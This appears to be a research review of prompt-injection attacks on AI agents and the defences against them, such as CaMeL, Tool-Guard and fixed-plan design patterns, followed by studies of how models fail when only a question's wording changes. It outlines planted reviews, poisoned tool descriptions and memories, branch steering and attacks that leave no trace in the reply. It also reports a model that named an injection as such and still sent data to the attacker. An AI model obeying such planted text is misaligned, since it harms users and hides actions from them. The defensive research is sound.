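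| Test of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, all tasks | not tested | 49 of 97 (51%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies on | 0 of 588 | 36 of 96 (38%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies off | 5 of 622 | 66 of 96 (69%) |

The banking results suggest that the fixed plan provides most of the security on this benchmark. Even without policies, fewer than 1% of the attacks succeeded. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool call or file that a sensible plan for the task would never include. Turning on the policies stopped the few remaining attacks but almost halved the number of completed tasks.

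In Nikolaou and colleagues' run, CaMeL didn't complete 48 tasks. In 22 of them, the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and the policies blocked most of the other 26. CaMeL protects against harm, but it will still carry out a plan based on a misunderstanding of the user's request.

A policy that blocks payments to untrusted accounts can also block ordinary work. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file, the account number comes from untrusted text, so the policy blocks the payment. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, whose planning model can approve specific exceptions before it reads any outside text. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

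In both of those runs, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation worked the same way. Labels can show that a payment request came from a file, but not whether the bill is genuine.

### What software can guarantee

Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees against prompt injection. Those guarantees depend on the interpreter that enforces them, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking of information. For example, if a secret causes the program to skip a step, the skip can reveal something about the secret, but CaMeL doesn't label the affected value as secret. CaMeL also restarts failed programs from outside the part of the software that tracks information, so repeated failures can leak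 more.

Their own interpreter comes with a computer-checked proof of noninterference. Roughly, if an observer may not see certain data, changing that data must not change the probabilities of what the observer does see. The proof does not rule out leaks through whether the program finishes. It does cover programs that a model writes while the agent is running, which matters because nobody can inspect those in advance. This is closer to the assurance that encryption offers, but it covers only the flow of information, not whether the agent's answers are correct.

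Noninterference can also be too strict. If a user asks an agent to tell a stranger when the user is free, the reply has to depend on private data, which noninterference forbids even though the user asked for it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore compares an agent with a hypothetical reference agent that runs the same plan under the same controls but whose model never obeys untrusted text. This separates the harm from obeying planted text from the risks of the plan itself.

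### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

Fixing the plan in advance works best when the agent can know what it will have to do. It can't know this for a request such as "do what Anna asks in her email". *APEX* (2026) notes that an agent cannot express such a task at all if the planner never sees untrusted data. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that a missing software component can also break a fixed plan, while an ordinary agent would read the error message and try something else. Enforced limits can therefore conflict with outside checks, because error messages and documents are only useful if the planner can react to them.

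The problem is more severe for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) made the planner write a complete program before it saw the screen, with branches for situations such as an unexpected cookie banner. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without this restriction.

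An attacker could not add steps to these plans but could influence which branch the agent took, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For instance, a fake cookie banner could get the agent to click an advertisement that led to a malicious site. Policies help less here than with email, because "click at this position" has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to.

Dividing work between several agents can also let planted instructions through. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent queried a database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. Each ran CaMeL without policies. When the coordinator passed on a summary of the database results, the messaging agent treated it as part of its user's request. An instruction planted in the database could then change the messaging agent's plan, and private data about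 job applicants went to an outside address.

This kind of attack rarely succeeded in a larger test. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran it on five models. On average, 12.9% of attack attempts succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The rate fell to 0.0% when the team made agents pass data and instructions through separate channels. But most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, although the team warns that stronger attacks might succeed.

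On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks for groups of agents, CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The separate data channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Better models seem to be better at writing plans in advance, so the loss may continue to shrink. Yet if newer models also resist most attacks by themselves, developers may see less reason to accept it.

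### Design patterns for narrower agents

CaMeL is meant for general assistants, but many agents have a much narrower job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language models can give reliable safety guarantees. They recommend restricting each agent to what its job requires. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to achieve this, at least in part.

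| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get the model to pick the wrong action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a document into the wrong category |
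| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles outside data only by name, and a quarantined model reads it | Corrupt a value that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before the data arrives, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

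The patterns differ in how much damage an attack can still do. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and has access to every tool, a single malicious file could make it send other documents to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. At worst, the malicious file is misclassified as an invoice, which the attacker could also achieve by submitting a fake one.

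Context minimisation deals with attacks in the user's own prompt, which the other patterns mostly do not address because they treat the user as trustworthy. For example, a customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. If the chatbot turns the request into a database query and then loses access to the original message, the customer's arguments can no longer affect the quoted price.

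Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten cases, from booking assistants to software engineering. They propose designs but don't measure how well they perform, so the cases show how developers could restrict an agent but not how many tasks the agent could no longer do for users.

### Tool descriptions and isolated planning

Even a planner that never reads an email usually reads descriptions of its tools, which may come from outside companies. An attacker who controls the description of a minor tool can use it to make the planner misuse an important one, even if the agent never calls the minor tool. Fixing the plan before reading any data doesn't prevent this, because the planner reads the attacker's text before making the plan.

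In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a defence called Tool-Guard, which uses what they call isolated planning. The planner sees the tool descriptions, but Tool-Guard checks each proposed call without using them. It checks whether the call fits the user's request and the steps so far, and whether details such as a recipient's account number came from the request or from earlier tool results. If a call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves the tool into a separate group. The planner then plans the next step twice, seeing only one group's descriptions each time, so that a malicious description in one group can't influence the use of tools in the other.

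In a test on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, malicious descriptions succeeded in 10 of 97 tasks without Tool-Guard and in none with it. The team then used PAIR, the automated search for jailbreaks, to improve the descriptions for an attacker who knew how Tool-Guard worked. The improved descriptions succeeded in 15 tasks without Tool-Guard and 2 with it. Tool-Guard is thus fairly resistant to this adaptive attack, but both its checks rely on a language model's judgment and, unlike a rule in ordinary software, may give the wrong result on an untested input.

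The checks stop the attacks, while planning in separate groups mainly helps the agent complete ordinary tasks. When Shi and colleagues kept the checks but removed the groups, GPT-4o's attack success rate stayed at about 2%, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 72% to 56%. Agents with the complete defence used about 45% more tokens than unprotected ones and took 3.7 times as long. Attacks could still disrupt their work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Tool-Guard kept the average attack success rate at 0.4%, but the agent completed only 38% of its tasks under attack, compared with 62% without an attack.

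## The view that tools give attackers more to work with

Tool-Guard protects agents from malicious tool descriptions, a danger that a model without tools doesn't face. In *A Trembling House of Cards?*, Mo, Liao and colleagues (2024) sketched 12 hypothetical attacks on an imaginary assistant. They argued more generally that an agent is harder to secure than a model alone, because an attacker can target the model, any of the outside resources it uses, or the way they work together.

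A simple formula captures much of the argument. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability r₁ through one point of entry, r₂ through another, and so on up to rₖ. An attacker who can reach all of them and picks the weakest succeeds with probability

R = max(r₁, r₂, …, rₖ).

A new tool usually adds a term, so R rises or stays the same. R can fall only if the tool also protects the previous weakest point. An agent's mistakes can do more damage than a chatbot's, and long tasks give the agent more chances to make them.

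### Instructions hidden in ordinary material

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes something that the model will read later, instead of prompting the model directly. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants to see reviews of a doctor.

1. Plant. The attacker posts a review whose text is really a request to book an appointment.
2. Ask. The user, who knows nothing about this, asks the agent for the doctor's reviews.
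3. Fetch. The agent calls the review tool, which correctly returns what is on the page.
4. Obey. The software adds the review to the prompt. If the model treats it as a request, it calls the booking tool, and the user has an appointment they never asked for.

The attacker only has to post a review and guess that the agent can make bookings. They don't need the model's weights or the user's password, and they don't have to query the agent. The user's request was harmless and the review tool worked as intended, so checking either would reveal nothing wrong.

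### Other points of entry

Attackers can also target an agent through its tool descriptions. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) explains that a model chooses a tool by its description and never sees the code behind it. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 so that outside developers could offer tools to any agent. Whoever runs an MCP server also writes the descriptions of its tools.

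Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, gave 13 models the same tasks and the same planted text, which they put either in a tool's output or in its description. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1 the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model that was safer against one kind of attack was less safe against the other. But for most models, testing only tool outputs did not hide a large weakness. For the median model, it underestimated the higher of the two success rates by 1.4 percentage points.

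An attacker can also influence which tool the agent chooses, for instance by publishing a malicious tool with a name similar to a legitimate one, or with a description that claims it is the best available. An agent that chooses the malicious tool then sends it the request, which may include private details.

Attacks last longer on agents with memory, which save notes for later conversations. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that instructions planted in one session still influenced the agent in the next, without any further action by the attacker. Agents that saved and retrieved notes more freely were easier to poison. According to *MemPoison* (2026), text that reached memory through tools or other agents did more damage than text from users.

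A poisoned memory has little effect until the model receives a related request. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), an attack stored a false memory in 24 of 25 trials on both ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The full attack, from planting the memory to changing the model's later behaviour, had a success rate of 41% to 74% when the later request was closely related to the memory, but at most 1% when it wasn't. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier attack planted memories with over 95% success, but under largely idealised conditions.

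Attackers can also target agents that look at web pages by altering an image so slightly that people don't notice.

### From a wrong sentence to an action

When a chatbot follows a planted instruction, it writes something false or harmful, which a person still has to read and act on. An agent may instead write a tool call, which ordinary software carries out immediately, so the user may have no chance to object before the agent sends an email or deletes a file.

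The model may recognise the attack and still carry it out. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) observed that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes correctly described a planted instruction as a prompt injection and then made the tool call that sent data to the attacker. Someone who read only the model's text would have concluded that it had resisted the attack.

Users may also never find out about an attack. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition that CAISI helped to analyse. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts, with success rates ranging from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the conversation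 in advance and knew which action to aim for, so a real attacker would usually find it harder to succeed.

### How errors accumulate

Long tasks are fragile even without an attacker. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the agent succeeds with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. At 95% per step, the probability falls to about 36%.

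Checks can recover much of this loss. Suppose a check after each step catches 80% of mistakes, never raises a false alarm, and lets the agent try that step once more. Each step then succeeds with probability

0.99 + 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.99 ≈ 0.998,

and the whole task succeeds about 96% of the time. A single check at the end that catches 80% of failed tasks, followed by one complete retry, would give about 94%.

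An attacker undermines the assumption of independence. Retrying a step will probably fix a random slip, but a planted instruction is still on the page when the agent returns to it. One successful step in an attack can also make the next more likely to succeed. To steal data in Zhan and colleagues' tests, an attacker had to get the agent to retrieve private information and then send it away. An agent based on GPT-4 took the first step in 32.7% of cases and, when it did, took the second 97.7% of the time, so 31.9% of the thefts succeeded. If the second step had also worked only 32.7% of the time, about 11% of the thefts would have succeeded.

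### Measuring injection in agents

Zhan and colleagues' benchmark, InjecAgent, combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. The attacker instructions include unlocking the user's front door and forwarding medical records. The team tested 30 agents. Some ran on general models that received written directions for using tools, and others ran on models that their developer had fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of tool calls.

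| GPT-4 agent | Plain attack | Reinforced attack |
|---|---|---|
| With written directions | 23.6% | 47.0% |
| Fine-tuned for tool use | 6.6% | 7.1% |

These figures are the percentages of valid test runs in which the attack succeeded. The paper's introduction gives 24% for the first agent and 7.1% for the second, but those two figures come from different attacks. When both agents face the same attack, the comparison favours fine-tuning even more in the reinforced case. The results are now mainly of historical interest. The set-up was also simple, with simulated tool responses and each test starting just after the agent had received the attacker's text.

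*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the main test of CaMeL, has agents carry out complete tasks in working copies of everyday software. It pairs user tasks with attackers' goals to create 629 test cases. Ordinary code then checks the state of the software to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. The team avoided using a language model as the judge because the planted text might deceive it too.

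| Model | User's task completed, no attack | User's task completed, under attack | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |

The paper's introduction gives an attack success rate below 25% for the best agents, which doesn't match these results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the chat tasks, where attackers controlled much of what the agent read, they reached their goal against GPT-4o 92% of the time.

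More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often fail at the attacker's task for the same reason they fail at the user's. Attacks on Command R+ succeeded only 1.0% of the time, but the model also completed only a quarter of its ordinary tasks. Competence explains only part of the difference, because Claude 3 Opus was about as capable as GPT-4o and attacks on it succeeded less than a quarter as often.

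Attacks also made the agents less useful. The share of users' tasks that GPT-4o completed fell by 19 percentage points under attack.

### One altered picture

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested agents that shop, browse classified advertisements and read a forum. The attacker was an ordinary seller or poster who could change only their own listing. In the main experiments, the attacker altered one product image, which took up less than 5% of what the agent saw. Each pixel shifted by at most 16 steps on a scale of 256, which is within a common standard for changes too small for people to notice. The 200 attacks had goals such as making the agent misjudge a product's colour or put the wrong item in the shopping basket.

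The highest success rate, 67%, was against an agent based on GPT-4V. Like many web agents of the time, it used a captioner, a smaller model that describes images in words for the main model. The attacker had white-box access to the captioner but not to the main model. The same attack succeeded 31% of the time when the main model was GPT-4o. Without a captioner to target, the attacker had to develop the image changes using other image models and hope they would also work on GPT-4o, and the success rate fell to 10%. The captioner was meant to help the agent understand images, but it also made the agent much easier to attack.

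Wu and colleagues then added two kinds of checker to the GPT-4o agent. An evaluator reviews a finished attempt and can send it back once with comments. A value function scores several possible actions and picks the best one.

| What the altered image reached | Success with an evaluator | Success with a value function |
|---|---|---|
| Main model only | 25% | 26% |
| Main model and checker | 36% | 38% |
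| Checker only | 8% | 8% |

Without a checker, the attack succeeded 31% of the time. Adding a checker therefore made the agent safer if the checker never saw the altered image, but less safe if it did. A deceived checker accepted bad attempts more readily, rejected some good ones, and wrote comments that steered the agent towards the attacker's goal. The exact size of these effects is uncertain, because a difference of five or six points across 200 tasks is only 10 to 12 tasks.

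The results suggest that a check improves the odds against an attacker only if it gets its information from somewhere the attacker can't reach. This condition applies to the earlier calculation, in which checks raised the success rate of a 20-step task from 82% to 96%. The study's overall success rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the team chose tasks that an agent could already complete and started each one on the page with the altered image.

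### Agents made to malfunction

An attacker may only want the agent to stop working. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to make agents repeat an action until they ran out of steps, or carry out a harmless but irrelevant one. They ran 144 test cases with more than 300 tools in an emulator, where a language model simulates the tools.

An agent based on GPT-3.5 failed at 15.3% of its tasks without an attack. The failure rate rose to 59.4% when an attacker told the agent to repeat an action, and to 26.4% when the attacker told it to take irrelevant actions. Attacks that automatically reworded the text or replaced letters with similar-looking characters had almost no effect, with failure rates of 14.2% and 15.1% respectively.

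In the emulator, the attack was part of the user's own instruction, so the 59.4% doesn't measure indirect injection. The team also built two working agents to compare points of entry. The table gives the success rates of injected instructions.

| Point of entry | Email agent, repeated action | Email agent, wrong action | Spreadsheet agent, either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 90% | 75% | 85% to 90% |
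| Email or file | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The spreadsheet agent ignored instructions in its files, perhaps because it treated them as data for its calculations. But when an attacker controlled this agent directly and it passed its results to an email agent, attacks on the email agent succeeded 75% to 80% of the time. Attacks through memory failed, unlike in the results from 2026, possibly because the older agents hardly used their memory.

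The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to the danger. Under the repetition attack, agents with one or two sets of tools failed 60% of the time, and those with three failed 50% of the time. The type of tool mattered more than the number. This fits the formula for R, because adding a tool leaves the maximum unchanged unless it creates a weaker point of entry.

### Capable models as targets

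*AgentDojo*'s finding that more capable models are easier to attack reappeared in a much larger test of MCP tools. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made 405 malicious tools by modifying copies of 304 benign ones. They ran 2,000 attacks on agents based on ten models, using real tools. The attacks used tool names, descriptions, responses and parameters (the details an agent must supply when it uses a tool). The average attack success rate was 40.35%.

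The models that completed the most user tasks under attack also tended to be the most vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.8 across the ten models. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 86% of its tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 61% of the time. The small Llama 3.1 8B completed 34%, and attacks on it succeeded 20% of the time. This is probably again because the attacker's task also required the agent to use tools well.

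GPT-5 was an exception. It completed 84% of its tasks with an attack success rate of 37%, below the average. Zhang and colleagues combine the two figures into one score,

net resilient performance = share of tasks completed × (1 − attack success rate),

on which GPT-5 ranked highest with 53%. Its weaknesses were very uneven. Tool responses that impersonated the user or reported a false error fooled it about 1% of the time or less, but instructions in tool descriptions succeeded 49% of the time. Almost every time a tool asked for a detail it didn't need, GPT-5 supplied it. This last kind of attack had the highest average success rate, 76.5%, but the paper's example of such a detail is the name of the language model, which is a fairly minor leak.

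The link between capability and vulnerability seems to have weakened in newer models. In November 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli published tests of 18 models against malicious MCP tools. Attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in 0.4% of cases and against Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5%, compared with 49.7% for Amazon's older and less capable Nova Pro. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, models with higher scores on a science test were slightly less vulnerable on average, but the relationship was not statistically significant. The competition's analysts think a developer's training methods matter more than raw ability. Training can make hijackings rare, although a hijacked agent is more effective if it uses tools well.

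An attacker can also reuse attacks that work on a robust model against other models. The few competition attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks developed on the most vulnerable models rarely worked on the most robust ones.

### Agents without enforced limits

Defenders of tools reply that most of these experiments tested agents with hardly any protection outside the model. Shaikh and Montaruli's study supports this. They ran their attacks through 12 frameworks, the software packages developers use to connect models to tools, and read the code of each, finding no deliberate defence against malicious tool descriptions. The attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time in nine of the frameworks, which suggests that nearly all the resistance came from the models.

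Two frameworks had lower attack success rates because of restrictions that weren't designed to stop these attacks. One rejected tools with duplicate names, which cut the rate to 16.6%, and the other restricted how the agent could run tools, which cut it to 4.6%. Restrictions designed to stop the attacks should help more, as CaMeL's results suggest. The overall success rate of 22.9% includes attacks that did different degrees of harm. In most of the successes, the agent made the call the attacker wanted, but the researchers confirmed that secret data had reached the attacker in only 12.1% of them, or about 3% of all cases.

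Debenedetti and colleagues had already tested a simple limit on tools in 2024. The agent chose the tools it would need before reading any outside text, and the software made the others unavailable. An agent asked to summarise emails, for example, could read messages but not send any. The attack success rate against GPT-4o fell to 7.5%, and the agent completed 56% of its tasks under attack, compared with 50% without the limit. Zhang, Tan and colleagues likewise expect outside checks to stop many overtly harmful actions, such as bank transfers, but doubt they would catch an agent that merely repeats itself.

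Critics can answer that protections only help if they are installed. Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four vendors in five disclosures, and the vendors rejected all five. Limits on tools also can't block an attack without blocking the user's task when both need the same tools, as they did in 17% of AgentDojo's test cases. Some attacks don't need any additional tool call. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation and one listing contains text that makes the model favour it, the agent will recommend the attacker's hotel without doing anything a rule about tools could forbid.

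## Do current models still fail when only the wording changes?

Tools can't make up for a model that misreads the question, so the model's own reliability still matters. Researchers who think sensitivity to wording is built into these models expect harmless changes to keep producing wrong answers in new ones. Others expect training and longer reasoning to make such failures rare. This can be tested without an attacker, by altering questions in ways that don't change the correct answers and doing enough runs to separate the effect of the alteration from chance.

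### Fifteen changes that should not matter

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran a broad test of this kind at Meta. They made 15 changes to the questions of six multiple-choice tests, which cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic, and gave the original and changed questions to eight models. The changes fall into four groups, and the table shows how far four of the models' scores fell, in percentage points, under the most damaging change in each group, averaged over the six tests.

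| Kind of change | Examples | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, missing short words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding | Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the question | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| Augmentation | An added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
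| Paraphrasing | New vocabulary, new sentence structure or free rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues count a change as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions after the four riskiest word-level changes and found only five that failed this test. In one kind of failure, splitting the phrase "greater than" changed the question's logic. Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. They also rated nearly all of GPT-4o's paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5.

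The results are less reassuring under a stricter definition, which requires a change to preserve the text's meaning and not just the correct exam answer. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents an IBM library of 68 text changes and used a Llama model to judge whether altered texts still meant the same. For word-level changes, the model judged that they did only 74% of the time. This figure is very rough because the test used only six texts, but a change can easily alter what a sentence says without affecting the exam answer.

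The often-quoted drop of "up to 21%" in *Brittlebench* is in percentage points and comes from the smallest Llama model, whose accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when quotation marks surrounded the question. Larger models lost much less accuracy from such padding, but word-level changes lowered every model's accuracy by 6.5 to 9.4 points, regardless of size.

A single change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. The comparison did not include GPT-5 or Claude. Some of the six had such similar scores that a small shift was enough to swap them. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, for example, were less than two points apart. Still, anyone choosing between two such models by benchmark score could easily choose differently if the questions had a different layout.

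Combining changes lowered scores further. On one test, some pairs of changes lowered the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score by up to 45 points, and the result depended on which change came first.

The largest losses were in programming. Word-level changes cut the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on a coding test from 37.2% to 0.9%, mostly because the model copied broken words from the prompt into its programs, which then failed to run. These changes were probably not harmless, since a Python interpreter, unlike a human reader, can't ignore a stray space in the middle of a variable name.

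### Separating difficulty from sensitivity

A model's results on a test vary for two reasons: some questions are harder than others, and the same question may be answered correctly in one version and wrongly in another. Romanou and colleagues separate the two. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the version of the prompt. The total variance is then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

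The first term is the variance in the model's average accuracy across questions, which reflects differences in difficulty. The second term is the average variance across versions of the same question. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

Suppose a test has ten questions, each in many versions. A model always gets six right and two wrong, and gets the other two right in half of their versions. Its average accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The two unstable questions each have a variance of 0.25 between versions and the other eight have none, so the average across all ten is 0.05. The brittleness score is 0.05/0.21, or about 24%.

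Prompt sensitivity accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had lower total variance, but prompt sensitivity still accounted for more than a quarter of it.

A high brittleness score can mean that a model reliably answers most of a test and errs only on the unstable questions. If the model in the example learns to answer the two hopeless questions, its accuracy rises to 90% and the total variance falls to 0.09. The brittleness score then rises from 24% to 56%, although the two unstable questions are as unstable as before. Romanou and colleagues make a similar point about MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which many models now do about equally well. For judging whether models are becoming more stable, the variance between versions is more useful than its share of the total.

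### How large the losses really are

*Brittlebench* shows larger losses than an ordinary user would experience, partly because each word had a 50% chance of containing a typo by default, far more than in most people's typing. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points under these conditions, and it isn't obvious that people given the same text would lose less.

The 6.5- and 9.3-point losses also come from the worst of six word-level changes, which was extra spaces for Claude and typos for GPT-5. Averaged over all six changes, the losses were 3.2 and 5.5 points. The losses also varied a lot between tests. When the team resampled the six tests to estimate the uncertainty, the 95% range for GPT-5's worst loss was about 4 to 17 points.

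Each model answered each version only once, so any variation between runs counts as sensitivity to the prompt. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat the variance attributed to the prompt as an upper limit. Claude's score rose by 1.5 points when the team put spaces around the questions, a hint that differences of this size may be partly chance.

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. It scored 74.0% on the unaltered questions, while the much smaller Qwen3 32B scored 81.5%, so the test didn't measure GPT-5's full ability. Both commercial models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

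Some of the apparent errors may come from scoring. With worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to 10.7%, well below what random guessing would normally achieve. A confused model would do about as well as guessing, so Llama probably often failed to give its answer in a form the scoring software could read. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that problems like this cause much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and found that rigid scoring often rejected correct answers for using a synonym or different phrasing.

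This objection is strongest for small models and changes of format. It is less convincing for typos, which lower scores by a similar number of points across models that differ greatly in how well they follow instructions.

### Steady averages and unstable answers

Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem of single runs by asking each question 20 times with irrelevant text and 20 times without it. The added text was about 10,000 tokens of made-up words, which could neither help nor mislead a reader. The average reveals little about the results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All figures are in percentage points except the accuracy.

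| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Average drop in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall accuracy hardly changed, but it fell by about 16 points on the worst-affected 10% of questions and rose by a similar amount on others. Tran reports the same pattern for swaps between easily confused words such as "their" and "there". The swaps left each model's accuracy almost unchanged but altered about 50 answers.

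Chance has a large effect even with 20 runs. GPT-5.5's raw instability was 4.6 points, and the team subtracted the 2.2 points that chance alone would have produced.

Ambiguous questions don't seem to explain the changes in accuracy. Three models rated how ambiguous each question was, and their ratings had almost no relation to how GPT-5.4's accuracy changed. The affected questions also differed from model to model. The correlation between models was 0.00 on MMLU-Pro, although each model's own pattern was fairly consistent across two halves of its runs. A company therefore can't find the questions that are risky for its model by testing a different one.

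Even ten tokens of made-up words had some effect. Random web pages and earlier, unrelated questions also made answers unstable. A long conversation or a set of search results would plausibly do the same.

The evidence that training removes the weakness is mixed. GPT-5.5 was clearly more stable than GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro. But training that makes a model more accurate evidently doesn't make it more stable by default. In three families of small open models, the later training stages, which teach a model to follow instructions, made the models less stable. For Google's Gemma 4 12B, the average drop in the worst tenth rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points, while accuracy without added text rose from 58.5% to 78.5%.

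### Why typos do more damage than filler words

Typos are still the most consistent cause of errors, at least in small models. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested how well 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters could sort 500 requests to a voice assistant by purpose, such as setting an alarm. Among the 28 models that got more than 30% of the clean requests right, typos lowered accuracy by between 1.3 and 25.9 points. Swapping neighbouring words lowered it by 2.2 points on average, and removing punctuation made almost no difference.

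Changing everything to lower case had no effect at all on any of the 28 models, most likely because the requests were already in lower case. The largest loss from typos is also doubtful, because it came from a reasoning model and the test allowed only 20 tokens of output. A related model used up all 20 before it reached an answer.

More accurate models were not reliably more robust. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on clean requests, at 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy by 11.7 points. Its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, started at 62.4% and lost 1.3 points, so the two were about level on requests with typos. Ganesh and colleagues used a single random set of typos, and another set might narrow the difference between the two models' losses.

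In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated why typos are so harmful. They changed one letter in 10% of the words, or inserted fillers such as "um". On school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean text, 84.0% with fillers, 70.6% with neighbouring-key typos, and 56.9% with swapped letters. The unusual tokens that typos create distract the model from the words that matter. Length can't be the main cause, because fillers lengthen a prompt about as much as typos do.

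The team tried to undo the damage inside Llama 3.1 8B. Restoring only how strongly the model drew on each position made performance worse, because the model then concentrated on fragments that still had the wrong content. Restoring the content as well recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy, though this figure is uncertain because the experiment used only 100 problems.

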